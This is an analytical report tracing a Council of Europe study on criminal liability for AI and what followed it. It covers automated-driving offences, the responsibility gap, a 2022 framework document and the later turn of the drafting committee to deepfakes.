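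States could license the developers of AI systems and suspend a licence if a major criminal risk emerged. Gless and the group preferred this to an outright ban, which they thought would stifle the technology. They did not define a major criminal risk or say how a developer could appeal. Suspending a licence is normally an administrative measure, but the group had agreed in July to keep the instrument within criminal law.

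The study also doesn't make clear who would identify the risk. The passage on licences gives "the above-mentioned independent national body" as an example, but the study never introduces such a body. The only earlier mention, of "this independent national body", follows a list of tasks that states might consider. These include tracking prosecutions that involve AI, recording how the authorities obtained the evidence, and checking that national standards match the instrument.

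The July 2020 meeting probably explains this. The group agreed there to soften the language because some states might see no need for their own independent monitoring body. Gless and the secretariat seem to have removed the proposal for the body in the revision but overlooked two later references to it. As a result, readers can't tell whether the study still recommends one.

Gless and the group also wanted a mechanism to monitor how states implemented the instrument. Most monitoring committees can issue only non-binding opinions, but the group valued these as a collection of good practice that other bodies, including the European Court of Human Rights, could use.

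### Choices left to the CDPC

In her 2019 working paper, Gless listed three possible forms for the instrument: a protocol to an existing treaty such as the Budapest Convention, a new convention, and a recommendation or other non-binding text. In July 2020 the group replaced "convention" with "instrument", leaving the choice of form to the CDPC. Apart from a quotation of the mandate, the final text mentions a new convention only once, as one possible tool for starting negotiations and stressing their urgency.

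The proposals do not all need the same form. A recommendation could guide states on negligence or driver training, but it could not oblige a state to obtain a manufacturer's data for a foreign prosecutor. The case for common action is strongest for this kind of cross-border evidence. States could have combined a short treaty on evidence with a recommendation on liability, an option the study does not discuss.

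The group also left the scope open, with automated driving as the minimum. Some delegations had commented that the draft's title covered AI in general while its content was mostly about driving. The final text does mention other possible errors, such as a fraud detection tool that casts suspicion on an innocent customer, or a medical device that mistakes a malignant tumour for a benign one. But it does not analyse who would be liable for them, and the argument about cars crossing borders hardly applies to them. The study therefore supports an instrument limited to driving much better than a broader one. The Council of Europe's *AI and Criminal Law* (2020), a short notice about the study, described the recommended framework as one for driving automation.

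The final version omits some of what the group agreed in July. Several delegations had found the idea of socially accepted risk unfamiliar and legally unclear, so the group decided to add concrete examples, but the final text does not use the term. It also lacks a reference to redress mechanisms that the group had decided to keep. The omission of socially accepted risk is more serious, because states disagreed about the concept and their disagreement could prevent them from helping one another with prosecutions.

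In the conclusion, Gless recommended that the CDPC hold the international conference and set up the expert group to draft the instrument, which were the next two steps in its 2018 concept paper. The experts would start with harm caused by automated vehicles "or other AI deployment".

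## What governments and scholars did with the study

The CDPC discussed the study by videoconference on 3 and 4 November 2020. It congratulated Gless and the working group and set up a new group to draft an instrument on AI and criminal law, according to the Council of Europe. Delegates did not settle what form the instrument would take, but suggested that the instrument focus on vehicles and automated driving, the only subject the study had analysed in depth. In their decisions, they did not mention the international conference that Gless had listed as a next step.

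### Disagreement over a binding text

The new drafting committee first met in November 2021. Its chair, Jesper Hjortenberg of Denmark, who also chaired the CDPC, leaned towards a convention limited to automated driving, because the subject raises central questions of criminal law and cars cross borders. Some delegations agreed, but others had concerns about a binding text or thought it too early to discuss the form. The Council of Europe recorded several reasons: states had not harmonised their traffic rules, questions about evidence remained open, other international bodies were working on the subject, and the organisation had not yet settled the mandate of the committee that would negotiate its general treaty on AI.

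Gless told the same meeting that most states saw a need for new rules within an international framework. The 2019 replies do not establish this, and the discussion that followed showed that a state could want such a framework without wanting a treaty.

The committee therefore asked Hjortenberg, Gless and the secretariat to outline what an instrument would contain, and invited states to update their 2019 replies.

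### The framework document of April 2022

Gless drafted the outline, published as the Council of Europe's *Framework document* (2022). It has 25 numbered articles, most of them in treaty language that requires each party to adopt legislation. Some parts are unfinished, and the preamble and the article on purposes are blank.

Articles 14 to 19 deal with driving. Most of them require intent or recklessness. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and it is more serious than negligence.

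| Article | Conduct | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 15 | Using a highly automated vehicle that is not roadworthy, whose user is unfit or unqualified, or that has no user accountable for the system | Intent (14) or recklessness (15) |
| 16 | Failing to take reasonable steps against a known risk of serious injury; operating the vehicle while unfit or unprepared; failing to respond to a takeover request for that reason | Intent or recklessness |
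| 17 | Failing to report a known and serious safety or security problem (applies to drivers and AI providers) | Intent or recklessness |
| 18 | Breaking traffic rules during automated driving | Not specified |
| 19 | Interfering with automated vehicles or road infrastructure, for example by hacking | Intent |

In the study, Gless had left open whether states needed new offences alongside ordinary negligence. Here she proposed some, most of which do not require a death. In the crash described in the questionnaire, a driver who ignored the drowsiness alert, fell asleep and missed a takeover request could be guilty under article 16. The prosecution would not have to prove that an alert driver could have prevented the death. A driver who was entitled to look away, received no request and knew of no danger would not be guilty under this article.

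The study's other question was whether a producer could be liable when the user had done everything right. Articles 7 and 8 would punish AI providers, meaning those who develop a system or have one developed, for breaching safety obligations. Article 7 lists examples, such as failing to monitor a system, investigate reported problems, notify the authorities or recall the system. States could choose to limit punishment to breaches that caused serious harm. A carmaker that knew about false braking and did nothing would be easier to prosecute under these articles than for causing a particular death.

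Articles 3 and 4 would not close the responsibility gap. If a carmaker met all its obligations and its car still killed someone, the carmaker would have committed no offence. Article 3 requires national law to "address the accountability gaps" created by autonomous systems, but does not specify how. Article 4 makes companies liable for offences that a senior person commits for their benefit, or that a senior person's lack of supervision makes possible. States can use civil or administrative liability instead of criminal liability, which would suit Germany. But liability still depends on a human having done something wrong. The document also contains no defence of socially accepted risk.

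Article 18 has a similar weakness, because it requires sanctions for traffic offences without saying who should receive them. A later article partly makes up for this. If a car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the provider and the user would both receive a notice. Authorities could then order the release of data a recipient needs for their defence. This is one of the document's more practical ideas, and it responds to a problem raised in the study, that defendants cannot challenge machine-generated evidence.

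The definition of a highly automated vehicle comes from the German Road Traffic Act. It covers cars that a driver can override at any time and that can hand control back to the driver, so it fits level 3 automation much better than driverless vehicles. Germany had passed its law on driverless vehicles the year before.

The largest omission is in the chapter on international co-operation. Cross-border evidence was the best argument for common rules, but the paragraph on exchanging it is only a short phrase followed by an ellipsis. Authorities could order people in their own territory to hand over data on how an AI system was designed, but they could demand only subscriber information from service providers that merely offer services there. The document also does not require cars to carry a black box.

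### Why the committee chose a recommendation

The committee discussed the document in Paris on 1 and 2 June 2022. Several members found the chapter on offences too broad, but the committee examined articles 14 to 19 in detail and acknowledged their value. According to the Council of Europe, some states were reluctant to accept a convention, at least at that stage, so the committee agreed to work towards a recommendation. Members thought a recommendation would give useful guidance to states that had few rules of their own or were outside the EU.

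That is a sensible reason for a recommendation, but the choice meant giving up binding duties to share evidence across borders.

Members also agreed that the text should refer to the Council of Europe's future general treaty on AI without including its obligations. Articles 7 and 8 defined their offences as breaches of those obligations, so Gless and the secretariat would have had to find another standard for developers or drop the offences.

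States spent much of the meeting describing their own law. Penney Lewis, for the United Kingdom, presented the Law Commissions' proposal to give users immunity for the way an automated car drives, which Parliament later enacted. France had presented its 2021 ordinances at the first meeting. Together with the borrowed German definition, these presentations suggest that national reforms shaped the committee's work more than it shaped them.

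Some participants worried that AI would soon make any text obsolete. The committee agreed to propose becoming a permanent group that would meet once or twice a year to follow developments. It also planned its next meeting for late 2022.

### Waiting for the Framework Convention

That meeting did not take place. According to the Council of Europe, the CDPC heard about progress on the general treaty in June 2023 and decided to reconvene the committee, possibly in the second half of 2024, then agreed in November 2023 to resume work only once the treaty had been adopted. The secretariat later acknowledged that waiting for the treaty had stalled the work for several years.

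A lack of staff may have contributed to the delay on AI. In June 2023 Carlo Chiaromonte, the CDPC's secretary, told delegates that he could not do all his jobs at once, because he had also become secretary to the group drafting a convention on environmental crime. The CDPC said it was deeply concerned, although it did not link the problem to the delay.

The treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. It requires states to ensure accountability when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but largely lets them choose the legislation. The EU ratified it in May 2026, and twenty parties had signed it by June 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force.

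Waiting for the treaty was defensible, because the two texts needed consistent definitions and the offences for developers were meant to rest on the treaty's obligations. But a driver's duty to stay fit to respond to a takeover request did not depend on the treaty, and the committee could have continued with articles 14 to 19. The CDPC's Bureau proposed delaying a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation until the treaty was ready, but most delegations preferred to approve it in November 2023. That text was nearly finished and prison services wanted it, whereas the drafting committee had only an outline.

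### The 2024 discussion paper

When work resumed, the subject had grown. The Committee of Ministers now wanted a legal instrument on criminal liability related to the use of AI in general, by the end of 2025. To prepare the discussion, Gless worked with a criminal investigation judge, Alfonso Peralta Gutiérrez. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, distinguished four situations:

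- Someone uses AI as a tool for an established crime, such as murder or theft. Existing law may be sufficient.
- Someone uses AI to cause harm in a new way or on a new scale. Examples are sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), the online grooming of children, and "Dark AI", meaning systems built for crime.
- Someone uses AI in good faith and it causes harm. A chatbot slanders a person, for example, or a self-driving car fails to recognise a sled crossing a motorway.
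- Someone designs, trains or deploys AI in breach of the Framework Convention. States could make some breaches a crime.

The responsibility gap belongs to the third situation. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez called it the "negligence dilemma" and repeated the argument and the tiger comparison from the 2019 questionnaire. They suggested a more definite solution than any in the study. States might limit criminal liability to people who fall short of the state of the art or fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk. They also mentioned alternatives, including stricter liability where automation encourages an offence, a narrow exemption for socially accepted risks, and no new legislation.

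The proposed limit would protect careful engineers, but it relies on a recognised state of the art. Car manufacturers have technical standards and an approval process. Developers of a general chatbot have much less guidance, so a court would have to decide for itself what a reasonable developer would have done.

The concept of socially accepted risk, which had been dropped from the final version of the study, later reappeared with a chatbot as the example. The chatbot is useful for spreading information but might make a false and possibly defamatory statement once in 10,000 uses. The definition is confusing because it includes risks that were unknown or totally unforeseeable. Nobody is negligent for failing to prevent those, so they need no special defence. The chatbot is the harder case because its developer knows the error rate and releases it anyway.

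Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez also suggested that states agree on a list of offences for which they would help one another without checking that the conduct was a crime in both countries. This would address the dual criminality problem that Gless identified in 2019. A recommendation could encourage such a list, though states would probably need a treaty to rely on it.

### How deepfakes replaced driving

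The CDPC approved a new questionnaire in June 2025. The draft had one short question on the negligence dilemma, several on deepfakes and none specifically about automated driving. Twenty-seven states had replied by November, and Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez used the answers to prepare a mapping study, a survey of national law and practice. By then, according to the Council of Europe, the CDPC had an extra two years, until the end of 2027, to produce the instrument.

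According to Peralta Gutiérrez's *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (2026), half of the responding states reported court cases or investigations involving crimes committed or facilitated by AI. Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material made up 77 per cent of the reported offences. These figures are good evidence that police and prosecutors were dealing with deepfakes, but they offer little evidence about the need for rules on driving. Few highly automated cars were on European roads, and a ministry asked about crimes "facilitated" by AI would probably not think of a traffic accident.

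On 18 December 2025 the drafting committee, by then called a working group, concluded that the subject was too broad for a general instrument on AI and criminal law. The secretariat proposed focusing on deepfakes, and the group agreed, according to the Council of Europe.

Deepfakes raise a different legal problem from automated cars. In Almendralejo, Spain, minors used an AI application to turn photographs of girls into fake nude images, which then circulated in messaging groups. The courts convicted offenders but had difficulty deciding whether synthetic images fitted the existing definitions of pornography. The offenders had clearly acted deliberately, but it was uncertain which offence they had committed. When an automated car kills someone, the offence of negligent killing already exists, and the uncertainty is whether anyone is guilty of it. Rules on deepfakes will therefore do almost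 nothing to close the responsibility gap.

The Council of Europe reported that at the start of 2026 the secretariat decided the next phase needed a legal practitioner and continued with Peralta Gutiérrez alone. This ended Gless's role as the group's expert, which began in 2019.

Sixteen of the group's 19 national delegations answered a further questionnaire in January 2026. Twelve supported an instrument on deepfakes, Germany and the United Kingdom opposed one, and two did not answer. Delegations could choose more than one form for the instrument. Eleven chose a recommendation, four a protocol to an existing convention and three a new convention. Support was strongest for covering synthetic child abuse material and sexual deepfakes made without consent. It was weaker for deepfakes that damage reputations or mislead voters, where some delegations feared for freedom of expression.

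The objections went beyond deepfakes. Norway had not identified an urgent need for any new instrument on AI and criminal law. The Netherlands, whose criminal law applies whatever technology an offender uses, wanted to know where existing treaties left gaps. The United Kingdom saw no need for an instrument and disputed the secretariat's description of the focus on deepfakes as unanimous, recalling that delegations in December had disagreed on whether to pursue an instrument. A clear majority favoured continuing, but Peralta Gutiérrez recorded enough reservations to show that the secretariat's "unanimously agreed" was too strong.

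In February 2026 the group approved the final mapping study, and a majority confirmed the choice of a recommendation. The United Kingdom questioned whether the CDPC's mandate was still valid, but the Bureau decided in March that the mandate did not need to be reconsidered.

The instrument due by the end of 2025 therefore did not appear. By June 2026 the group had a "zero draft", or first working text, of a recommendation on deepfakes. It had discussed the draft in May and widened its scope from sexually explicit images to intimate ones. It planned to go through a revised version section by section in October 2026, before the CDPC's plenary meeting of 24 to 26 November. In July 2026 the Council of Europe's web page for the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law*, still described the drafting committee's focus as vehicles and automated driving.

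### Approval, criticism and mention

The CDPC, which had commissioned the study, gave it the clearest approval. Many delegations also praised Gless's presentation of the subject in 2021. They were later reluctant to accept a convention, which suggests that they valued her analysis but did not accept all of her proposals.

Governments' criticism was mostly about the instrument. At the 2021 and 2022 meetings, delegations objected to its form, timing and breadth, but the secretariat's reports include no challenge to the account of negligence. This is weak evidence that delegations agreed with the account, because officials negotiating a text have little reason to debate legal theory, and short meeting reports may omit such a debate.

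The International Association of Penal Law, a scholarly body with observer status at the CDPC, sent two representatives to the November 2020 meeting, including its chairman, John Vervaele. The list of decisions does not record their opinion of the study. A book from Cambridge University Press lists the study in its *Table of Other Council of Europe Materials*, with a single page reference. The European criminal law journal eucrim covered the later work in *89th CDPC Plenary Meeting*, which lists the draft on deepfakes among the meeting's main topics.

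Gless wrote or co-wrote much of both the study and the later writing on it, so agreement between them needs to be interpreted with particular care. Ligeti and Peralta Gutiérrez endorsed her argument on negligence, which lends it some support, but they did so as her co-authors, not as independent reviewers.
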